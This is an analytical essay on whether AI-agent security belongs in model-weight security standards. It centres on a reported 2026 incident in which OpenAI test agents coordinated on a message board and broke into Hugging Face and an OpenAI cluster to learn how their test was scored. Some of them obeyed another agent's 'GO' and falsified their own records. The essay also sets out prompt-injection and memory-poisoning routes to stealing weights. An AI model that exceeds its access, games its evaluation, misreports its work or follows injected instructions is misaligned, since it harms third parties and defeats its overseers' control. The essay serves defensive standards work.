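AIUC-1 certifies agents that companies sell, but the best-documented agent incident of 2026 involved agents that were not for sale. In July, OpenAI models under internal testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI does not report that they took model weights. But the incident helps test whether agent security and weight security can be separated in practice, because a failure to contain agents led to them holding administrator access inside a leading AI company.

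### From a security test to a break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that carry out a model's actions, and turned off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among these 198, which make up 22% of the test.

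The dates below come from that account and from the longer technical report that OpenAI published with it on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents in a shared internal service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices such messages and unintended internet access |
| June 27 | An alert leads responders to the agents' activity, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
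| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over the shared service, and begins to rebuild it |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| July 19 | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, and an alert starts an investigation |
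| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face break-in |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many already had the answers to their tasks but wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

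The counts are approximate because Wijk and colleagues had over a thousand very long transcripts to examine and used AI tools for much of the reading. They describe these tools as often unreliable.

### What the agents reached

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production servers, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They went from one server to administrator access across several clusters (groups of computers managed together) in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face stores many organizations' models, but OpenAI's list of what the agents took doesn't include any models.

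OpenAI describes the activity on its own computers as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face breach. On July 19, agents gained full control of a research cluster that supported the sandboxes. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security-monitoring tool, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. According to an OpenAI account public by November and quoted in the commentator Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents that day built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

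OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data or its products. The agents had also planted a substitute for a trusted software package, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other part of its system ran it.

OpenAI's two August accounts mention model weights only in describing the company's response. By July 23, OpenAI had shut down the family of internal models involved and locked down their weights. It then moved the weights to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original research locations and began replacing the encryption keys. Neither account says that agents opened or copied any weights, or that the weights were out of reach. METR's investigation can't settle either point because it didn't cover the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure.

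The lockdown is not evidence of a theft, because OpenAI had a good reason to stop anyone, including its own staff, from running a model that had just attacked another company. But the removal of copies suggests the weights had been in more places than OpenAI now considers safe.

### Risks that the catalogs already listed

OWASP published its agentic Top 10 in December 2025, seven months before the break-in. At least six of its ten entries describe something the agents did.

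| What the agents did | Closest OWASP agentic risk |
|---|---|
| Used a permitted internal service for purposes OpenAI had not intended | Tool Misuse and Exploitation |
| Used credentials that belonged to other people | Identity and Privilege Abuse |
| Planted a substitute for a trusted software package | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
| Acted on messages from agents whose authority they had not checked | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication |
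| Drew hundreds of other agents into a shared plan | Cascading Failures |
| Left their assigned task and falsified parts of their own records | Rogue Agents |

The behavior in the fourth row had serious consequences. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorized harm to Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and continued. For the last row, Wijk and colleagues found falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale.

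MITRE ATLAS fits the break-in less well because it mostly describes attacks on AI systems, and here the AI systems were the attackers. But by July it covered some of the steps, with a Command and Control tactic for directing compromised computers remotely and techniques for extracting data by conventional hacking and through an agent's tools.

The scale of the attack was new. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorization, and neither OWASP nor MITRE had an entry for hundreds of agents from separate test runs organizing themselves. One would be worth adding, but the advice in it would probably be familiar. OpenAI's lessons from the incident include least privilege, isolation and strong authentication, which it says remain as vital as ever.

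More frequent revisions would therefore have done little to prevent the break-in. The first message on May 12 and the alert on July 19 were 68 days apart, less than one AIUC-1 release cycle. During that time, nobody outside OpenAI knew enough to add the agents' behavior to a catalog. OpenAI's staff saw early signs, but the people who noticed the messages in May and the leaders who handled the July outage did not have the same information.

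OpenAI also had protections it wasn't using on these tests. It says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors knowing what the agents had done. But even a less effective monitor might have caught some of the 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged.

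A standard for deployed applications might not have covered the tests. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the attack. Under AIUC-1, a company chooses which product to submit, so a certificate for a customer-service product doesn't cover the agents in the company's research department. OWASP's categories, such as Excessive Agency, are broad enough to apply to an internal agent, however.

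### Weight-security measures for the computers involved

RAND's weight-security measures may not have covered the compromised cluster either. A sandbox doesn't need to hold any weights, because the model can run on other machines and send its actions to the sandbox. A standard that covered only the machines that store or load weights could therefore have excluded the cluster. If the standard also covered every computer from which someone could reach the weights, it might have included the cluster, depending on what the stolen credentials gave access to. OpenAI's accounts of the break-in don't provide enough detail to tell.

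If the measures had applied, several would have been useful:

- At SL3, weights stay on centralized, dedicated devices, so control of a sandbox cluster would not by itself expose them.
- At SL4, the hardware limit on outgoing data would have slowed any attempt to copy the weights.
- In the SL5 draft, the network has no internet connection, so agents on it could not have reached Hugging Face.

These would have limited the damage from an attack that no catalog had fully described, and none of them depends on predicting that agents would start a message board.

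Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each of the independent layers of security that RAND requires, two at SL3 and four at SL4. The chance of getting through all of them is

0.1^2 = 1% with two layers, and 0.1^4 = 0.01% with four

but only if the layers really are independent. In July, several of OpenAI's restrictions could fail together because the sandboxes all relied on the same shared service. One of the company's main conclusions is that its controls have to be independent of one another. An auditor who only counted layers could have missed this.

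The incident is also hard to place in RAND's classes of attacker, because the agents were outsiders to Hugging Face but more like insiders to OpenAI. They started on OpenAI's network with credentials it had given them. RAND's third class includes insiders, and the SL5 draft treats misaligned AI as an insider threat.

Comparing the labor involved is harder. If all 700 agents had worked on the attack for two days, they would have put in

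700 × 2 = 1,400 agent-days

RAND's third class is ten professionals working for several months, or about 630 working days if "several" means three. The fourth is 100 specialists working for a year, or about 25,000 working days. The attack would fall between the two, but the comparison is very rough because many agents duplicated one another's work, and an agent's day of work may be worth much more or much less than a specialist's. RAND's classes would be easier to apply if a future edition explained how to count agents.

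### Agents as a route to a developer's internal systems

No outsider directed OpenAI's agents, which were trying to get a better test score. An attacker who wanted weights could try to exploit agents in the same position. For example, the attacker might hide an instruction on a web page telling a research agent to copy model files to another server. Because the agent would already be inside the network, the attacker would not need to break in.

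This risk is more plausible because an agent obeyed the "GO" message. An agent that obeys a stranger on a message board might also obey instructions on a web page. OpenAI acknowledges that its agents are not careful enough about whom they work with, and is training them to distrust unauthorized instructions.

OpenAI's remedies accordingly cover both agents and weights. It is building more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access, monitoring agents' reasoning and tightening access to model weights. A security team can't sensibly plan these separately, because giving agents fewer credentials also reduces the number of routes to the weights, and moving the weights to a better-protected network reduces the harm a runaway agent can do.

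The incident is good evidence against treating the two kinds of security as unrelated. It is weaker evidence about how many standards there should be, because a company could follow one standard for agents and another for weights as long as one of them covered internal agents. The incident is also less relevant to ordinary customer-facing products. An email assistant that runs on a separate network and has no access to research systems is a much less likely route to the weights.

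### Whether threats to weights change slowly

The argument from speed assumes that threats to weights change more slowly than threats to applications. That assumption is reasonable for walls, doors and radio shielding, but much less convincing for the software that controls access to the weights, because AI is making software flaws faster to find.

Between June 26 and July 13, OpenAI's agents found and used at least five previously unknown flaws in software at OpenAI and Hugging Face. On July 19 they also adapted a publicly available attack on a recently disclosed flaw. A standard for protecting model weights might give companies 30 days to install an important security update, which would be too long if attackers could exploit a flaw on the day it was disclosed.

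The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries had warned of this a few weeks earlier, in a joint statement that NSA's *News & Highlights* dates to June 22. According to ExecutiveGov, they said AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* reports that the agencies expected advanced hacking capabilities to become widely available within the year, and quotes their summary: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The statement is a forecast and cites no specific intelligence, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than three weeks later.

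METR has measured the wider trend. In November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, it reported that the length of task AI models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, is doubling about every 3.6 months. Over a year that comes to

2^(12 / 3.6) ≈ 10

or a tenfold increase. The tasks are mostly software work in general, so the result doesn't directly measure how fast models find security flaws. But finding flaws takes many of the same skills, and RAND wrote its weight-security measures in 2024, before most of this progress.

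### The attack on HAWK

Even cryptography, one of the most stable parts of security, is changing faster. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures, which let a computer check who approved a piece of data and whether anyone has altered it. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. In work published on July 28, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher found an attack that effectively halves its key strength. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that the model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs.

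Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving the strength cuts that work by far more than half. Going from 128 bits to 64, for example, would divide the work by 2^64, or about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

HAWK had not been deployed, so no company had to replace anything and the attack put no weights at risk. It could be seen as a success for the review process, since the flaw was found before anyone relied on the scheme. But signatures help protect weights, and if the scheme behind the SL5 draft's signed-code rule failed after a company had adopted it, an attacker might be able to pass off malicious code as approved. The attack cost $100,000, well within the $1 million budget of RAND's third class of attacker.

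HAWK may not be an isolated case. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #197* on December 3 that US agencies had issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. The government and eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Companies that protect weights with older methods would have to switch too.

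A standard for securing weights that named a particular signature scheme could therefore need an urgent correction, even if its rules on buildings stayed the same for a decade. Approved algorithms would be better listed separately, as they are for FIPS 140. Lists of approved software and deadlines for installing updates could also go in a document that is easier to revise.

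## Does the difference in speed justify separate standards?

Security documents about agents are not consistently revised faster than those about model weights. The table compares 15 documents, including older standards from other fields. A dash means no figure is available.

| Document | Revision interval | Development time | Content turnover | Who decides | Audits against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
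| OWASP LLM Top 10 | 15 and 21 months | – | 10% in the latest edition, or about 70% counting expanded entries | OWASP, partly by practitioners' vote | No |
| OWASP agentic Top 10 | One edition | More than a year | – | OWASP | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | About 3 months, then monthly from May 2026 | About 5 months for one outside contribution | 14% in the September 2025 update | MITRE | No |
| MITRE ATT&CK | 6 months | – | About 1% net growth in the latest edition | MITRE | No |
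| ISO/IEC 27090 | One edition | About 4 years | – | National standards bodies | No |
| FIPS 140 | 7 and 18 years | About 14 years for the latest edition | – | NIST and the US Secretary of Commerce | Yes |
| OWASP ASVS | 4 years on average, 6 for the latest | – | 91% | OWASP | Voluntary |
| RAND weight levels | One edition | – | – | RAND | No |
| RAND insight levels | One edition | At least 14 months | – | RAND | No |
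| SL5 draft | One version | About a year | – | SL5 Task Force | Not yet |
| NIST SP 800-53 | 3 years on average, 7 for the latest revision | About 3 to 5 weeks for small releases | A few percent in Release 5.2.0 | NIST | Yes, at federal agencies |
| NIST AI overlays | No edition | Almost 16 months so far | – | NIST | No |
| Smart-card attack list | About 32 months | – | – | Expert group, national authorities and the European Commission | Yes |
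| PCI DSS | About 4 years from version 3.2.1 to 4.0 | – | – | PCI council | Yes |
| AIUC-1 | 3 months | – | At least half in six months, including clearer wording | AIUC | Yes |

How fast a document changes depends more on how many parties have to agree than on whether it is used for audits. AIUC-1 and FIPS 140 both lead to certificates, but AIUC changes its requirements every quarter, while NIST once went almost 18 years without revising FIPS 140. A single organization controls each of the fastest documents, and the slowest need approval from governments or national bodies. ASVS is an exception, because OWASP took six years to revise it without needing anyone else's approval.

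Broad categories usually last longer than their contents, whoever publishes them. In 2026, OWASP kept all ten categories and renamed only one, but expanded much of the text under them. RAND's classes of attacker have stayed the same since 2024, although some of its recommended defenses are out of date.

### The argument from speed

Nobody appears to have published a full argument for keeping agent security out of weight-security levels because of speed. The version below is a reconstruction:

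1. Attacks on agents change fast.
2. Weight-security levels have to stay the same for years, because companies use them to plan buildings, hardware and staffing.
3. One standard can't both change fast and stay the same.
4. Application and agent security therefore belongs outside the weight-security levels.

The closest published position is Anthropic's. In January 2026, CAISI used NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) to ask the public how to secure AI agents. Anthropic (2026) replied that the technology is "evolving too quickly for mandated designs". It thinks NIST can test a model's own defenses in a fairly standard way, but defenses built into a particular product are harder to standardize from outside. If NIST writes standards for products, Anthropic wants it to have the resources to keep up.

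Anthropic therefore accepts much of the claim about speed, but it asks for shared tests and information instead of a second set of requirements. Its response doesn't discuss weight-security levels. Anthropic sells agents and would have to follow any requirements NIST wrote, so it has an interest in keeping them light.

*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reviewed more than 80 substantive responses to NIST's request for information and found that most respondents wanted NIST to build on its existing frameworks. The most common request, from Amazon, Microsoft and many others, was to add overlays or profiles for agents rather than create a parallel framework. NIST's own review, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), similarly found wide agreement that established security principles still apply to agents but need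 adapting.

These responses are good evidence against designing agent security from scratch, but weaker evidence about weight-security levels, which NIST didn't ask about. NIST also pointed respondents to its existing frameworks and asked whether those frameworks needed extensions for agents, which may have encouraged the most common answer.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, treats the speed of AI as a reason to develop the shared framework faster. In *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), FDD asks NIST to prioritize its overlays for agents and publish interim guidance for agencies that can't wait. NIST has since planned to publish the agent volume last.

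### How well each step holds up

Attacks on agents change fast, but mostly in their wording and technique. CAISI's testers succeeded far more often when they used new messages for the same type of attack. Most of the agent techniques that MITRE added in September 2025 were familiar methods applied to a new target.

A list of weaknesses might change less often than a list of attacks, because many attacks can exploit the same weakness. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) sorts the weaknesses of generative AI into 31 classes by where in the system they arise. RAND published it only in July 2026, so it's too early to know how well the classes will last.

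Some of the change comes from AI companies, not attackers. Anthropic alone makes agents that browse the web, agents that write code and systems in which several agents work in parallel, and each needs different controls. A rule written for one design could become obsolete even if nobody invented a new attack. In March 2026 Anthropic also thought most attackers still made more money from phishing and ransomware than they could from attacking agents. It based its list of threats on research and red-teaming, not observed incidents. The rapid growth of the catalogs may therefore reflect researchers' abilities more than actual criminal attacks.

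Weight security needs stable requirements for the buildings, hardware and staffing that Thiergart and colleagues put first, but not for update deadlines or signature schemes, which may have to change quickly.

Agent security has slow parts too, as the next table shows.

| | Can stay the same for years | Needs frequent updates |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Shielded rooms, limits on outgoing data, staff vetting | Update deadlines, approved algorithms, filters on model inputs |
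| Agents | Minimum access, separate identities, isolated environments | Test messages, attack detectors, lists of trusted tools |

Speed is a reason to separate the two columns, not the two rows as the argument concludes. Even if the argument's three premises were true, a standards body could put everything that changes fast in one document and everything that changes slowly in another.

FIPS 140, the smart-card scheme and the SL5 draft all combine fixed requirements with parts that can change separately, so the claim that one standard can't do both is the weakest argument for separate standards.

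These examples leave some doubt about whether the difference in speed justifies separate standards. The public smart-card list changes slowly, and the PCI council dropped its clause on following current outside guidance. None of the 15 documents combines construction rules that must last for years with attack requirements that change every quarter.

Anthropic suggests that industry groups could move faster than traditional standards bodies. Its example is the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools. Anthropic released it in late 2024, and it was widely adopted within months. About a year later, Anthropic gave it to the Linux Foundation. But developers adopt a protocol because it makes their products more useful, while security requirements usually cost them money, so the protocol's fast adoption is weak evidence that companies would accept strict security rules as quickly.

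### The best case for separate standards

A company that is building a secure data center needs to know that the rules won't change halfway through. Suppose a committee reopens a joint standard every year to add new attacks on agents, and each time there is a 10% chance that it also changes a construction rule. The chance of at least one such change during a three-year project is

1 − 0.9^3 ≈ 27%

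The committee could reduce this risk by promising not to revise the construction chapter before a fixed date, much like ISO's new stability dates. Supporters of separation can fairly reply that such a promise is hard to keep after a serious incident, when there is pressure to revise the standard, and that a separate document would give the committee less opportunity to reopen old disputes. But this argument supports separating the construction rules from the rest of weight security just as much as it supports taking agents out.

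The two subjects also concern different companies. Most businesses that use agents run them on someone else's model and have no secret weights to protect. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, ACT, a trade group for app developers, warned NIST that guidance written with the largest computing companies in mind could shut out small developers. A small business that uses a customer-service agent shouldn't have to read about shielded server racks.

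A joint standard could mark those requirements as not applicable to the florist. But then the florist and an AI company might both hold a level 3 certificate after meeting very different requirements, and customers would have to read the details to see what each had done. This is probably the best argument for separate standards, and it doesn't depend on how fast attacks change. The argument is weaker for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which both train models and sell agents.

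A joint standard might also weaken the protection of weights. Suppose a company meets level 4 for weights but only level 2 for agents, and it receives the lower grade under the joint standard. Its managers might spend their next security budget on agents because that would raise the grade, even if theft of the weights would do more harm.

Publishing two grades would avoid the problem, but it would also give supporters of separation most of what they want, since each subject would have its own levels. RAND already grades weights and algorithmic insights separately.

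### The best case for including agents

Agents inside an AI company may be able to reach the weights or the systems that protect them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a research cluster with no outside attacker directing them. Outsiders can also exploit coding assistants. RAND describes CamoLeak, a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that researchers demonstrated in 2025 by using prompt injection to extract source code and secrets, including Amazon cloud keys, from private repositories. At an AI company, a stolen key could open the storage that holds a model.

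An attacker may be able to influence the agent that has access to the weights by fooling one with fewer privileges. Anthropic points out that an agent is likely to trust another agent's output more than raw text from a web page. A malicious instruction can therefore gain authority as agents pass it along.

The usual reply is that this argument supports covering only some agents, because most have no connection to any weights. That is right about an email assistant on a separate network, but applying it more widely requires knowing which agents have a connection, and that can be difficult to establish. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent with no access to email finds it can send a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. A list of the agent's permissions could easily miss that route.

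A high weight-security level could also give people too much confidence in a company's products. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect that even voluntary NIST standards would become benchmarks in negligence lawsuits, federal purchasing and insurance. If weight-security levels were used in a similar way, an insurer might treat level 4 as evidence that a company's agents are safe, although Nevo and colleagues deliberately excluded the misuse of legitimate interfaces.

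There seems to be no published evidence that buyers or insurers make this mistake, perhaps because hardly anyone is certified against these levels yet. RAND's new name for them, "weight security levels", makes the mistake less likely. A joint label could mislead people too, as the EU's broad "high" label for smart cards can. A simpler remedy is to print on each certificate what it doesn't cover.

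### An unsolved problem instead of a fast-changing one

Another possible reason to keep agents out of the levels is that nobody knows how to make a model reliably resist prompt injection. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies support, calls prompt injection "a currently unsolved weakness" in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026). FDD cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which concluded that the problem may never go away completely. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that two research groups told NIST about attacks that adapt to a model's defenses and get past them more than 90% of the time.

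A level in a graded standard is a claim that a system can withstand a certain class of attacker. If level 4 required agents to resist prompt injection by state intelligence agencies, probably no company with a useful agent could reach it. The committee would have to leave the level empty or weaken the requirement, and weakening it might make level 4 less credible for model weights as well.

The two reasons for separation lead to different policies.

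| Question | If attacks change too fast | If prompt injection is unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Would more frequent revisions help? | Yes, companies would defend against newer attacks | Only a little, because the newest list still leaves models vulnerable |
| What should an auditor check? | Defenses against the latest attacks | Limits on the damage a fooled agent can do |
| When could the standards merge? | When attacks change more slowly | When someone finds a reliable defense |
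| What should happen to agents near the weights? | Frequent updates to their defenses | Strict limits, whatever the agents read |

The evidence fits the second explanation better. Prompt injection has ranked first in every OWASP list since 2023, and OWASP's basic advice to limit a model's privileges has barely changed. The explanations are also connected. New wording works so often because models can't reliably recognize instructions they shouldn't follow, so a general solution would probably make the constant rewording of attacks much less important.

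Even if prompt injection is unsolved, a standard can require companies to limit the damage it does. Anthropic argues that asking how much damage a compromised model could do is more productive than asking whether someone could compromise it. A model that falls for an injected message would do little harm in an isolated environment with few tools, but the same model falling for the same message could do a lot of harm if it had broad access to files and stored passwords. The Frontier Model Forum similarly wants to combine fixed controls with defenses that adapt.

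FDD recommends that designers start with the outcomes they can't accept and remove every path to them, a method that Idaho National Laboratory developed. FDD acknowledges that the method works best for clearly defined scenarios and needs monitoring alongside it. Weight theft is one such scenario. The requirement "An agent must not be able to send the weights outside the company" could stay the same for many years and would fit naturally in a weight-security standard.

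The SL5 draft already takes much the same approach to hostile data, since it doesn't rely on perfect detection. The lack of a reliable defense against manipulation is therefore a good reason not to grade how well agents resist it, but it is also a reason to include limits on agents that can reach weights.

AI companies increasingly want agents to help run their training systems, and those limits prevent agents from doing so. Strict limits would be easier to accept if they applied only to actions that could expose the weights.

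### Three designs and one attack

A hypothetical attack on an AI company's coding agents shows how different standards would apply. An attacker hides an instruction in the documentation of a public software package. A coding agent reads the instruction while fixing a bug and saves it in its notes as advice about backing up files. A week later, while working on a training job, the agent consults its notes and copies a model's weights to a server the attacker controls.

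A filter on incoming text might not stop the copying. Anthropic explains that with poisoned memory, a company may have scanned and cleared the text long before its agent acts on it. By then the agent appears to be reasoning normally from information it trusts.

Once researchers discover an attack, a company can take away its own agents' access the same day, whatever the standards require. The standards determine when other companies have to act and what their auditors check.

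If the two standards were unconnected, the editors of the agent standard would add a rule about instructions in saved notes. If they published every quarter, like AIUC, and needed three months to write a release, the rule would appear within about six months. A company audited once a year might have another 12 months to comply, for a total of 18. If the company could choose which products to submit, as under AIUC-1, it might never submit its internal coding agents.

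The editors of the weight standard would have to notice the attack and decide whether it exposed a gap. If their standard already barred all programs from exporting the weights, they wouldn't need to change anything. If it allowed trusted programs to make backups, the gap could last for years. RAND has gone more than two years without a second edition of its weight-security report.

The second design is a single standard with a dynamic reference. Suppose it requires companies to defend against every technique in the current version of ATLAS, with 12 months to adapt to each new one. MITRE might add the attack within a month, or within five if it took as long as Zenity's first contribution. Companies would have to comply within 13 to 17 months of the discovery. The design's main advantage is that the standard's own committee wouldn't have to do anything.

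But MITRE would then be setting requirements for companies without having to consider the cost of compliance. At its recent pace, MITRE adds about 50 techniques a year, and every company would have to work out what each one meant for its systems. The duty would also apply to agents with no connection to weights. Auditors would have trouble too, because ATLAS describes attacks without defining adequate protection. One auditor might accept a filter on the agent's notes, while another might insist on stricter access rules.

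The third design keeps separate standards but puts the same requirement in both:

- The company keeps a list of every agent that can reach the weights, directly or through another program or agent.
- None of these agents can copy or move weights unless two people approve.
- The environment in which an agent runs limits its outgoing connections, whatever the agent tries to do.

Parts of this design already exist. Thiergart and colleagues call for two people, at least one with the highest clearance, to authorize operations on weights. The design also resembles the overlays that Amazon and Microsoft requested, though nobody appears to have proposed this requirement for both kinds of standard.

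In the example, the agent would have followed the false advice and asked to copy the weights, and two people would have had a chance to refuse. If they missed the attack, the limit on outgoing connections could still have blocked the transfer. The weight standard wouldn't need a new rule, but the agent standard's editors could add the attack to their tests within three to six months. In the meantime, companies would check that their lists of agents were complete.

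| Design | Who has to change something | What changes | When companies must be protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate standards | Editors of the agent standard, and perhaps of the weight standard | A new rule for agents, and a new rule for weights if the editors notice a gap | Up to 18 months for agents, possibly years for weights |
| One standard with a dynamic reference | MITRE | A new catalog entry becomes a duty | After 13 to 17 months |
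| Separate standards with a shared requirement | Editors of the agent standard | A new test, while the shared requirement stays the same | Already required before the discovery |

The comparison favors the shared requirement because the requirement was written to stop this attack. A cleverer attacker might make the agent describe the copy so convincingly that both people approve it. The editors of the two standards would then have to agree on a stricter rule, such as having reviewers check the destination themselves instead of relying on the agent's description. NIST has released a small change about five weeks after publishing a draft. Two independent organizations would probably need longer, and if one delayed, the standards would contradict each other.

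They would also need a way to decide which attacks justify a change. When RAND chose attack vectors for its insight levels, one helpful condition was that a new vector had to require different security measures from the others. Under this condition, a reworded message wouldn't change the shared requirement, but a reliable way to deceive both reviewers would.

Human approval can also fail without a clever attacker. Anthropic warns that people start approving requests automatically when an agent takes hundreds of actions in a session. Requests to move weights should be rare enough for reviewers to examine each one, but an agent might avoid asking by combining actions that are each allowed, such as reading small parts of a model and including them in ordinary reports. Thiergart and colleagues describe a similar weakness in AI chips, where attackers can combine authorized operations to get data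 out. The limit on outgoing connections is important here because it doesn't depend on anyone recognizing the attack.

An agent could also copy the weights without an attacker, for example if it wrongly decided that making a backup was part of its job. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that its definitions of a security incident don't fit an authorized agent that causes harm. Anthropic points to the phrase "without lawful authority" in NIST's definition, since such an agent may have used only the access its owner gave it. A shared requirement would need a separate reporting rule for these cases, or its editors might never learn that an agent had found a way around the requirement.
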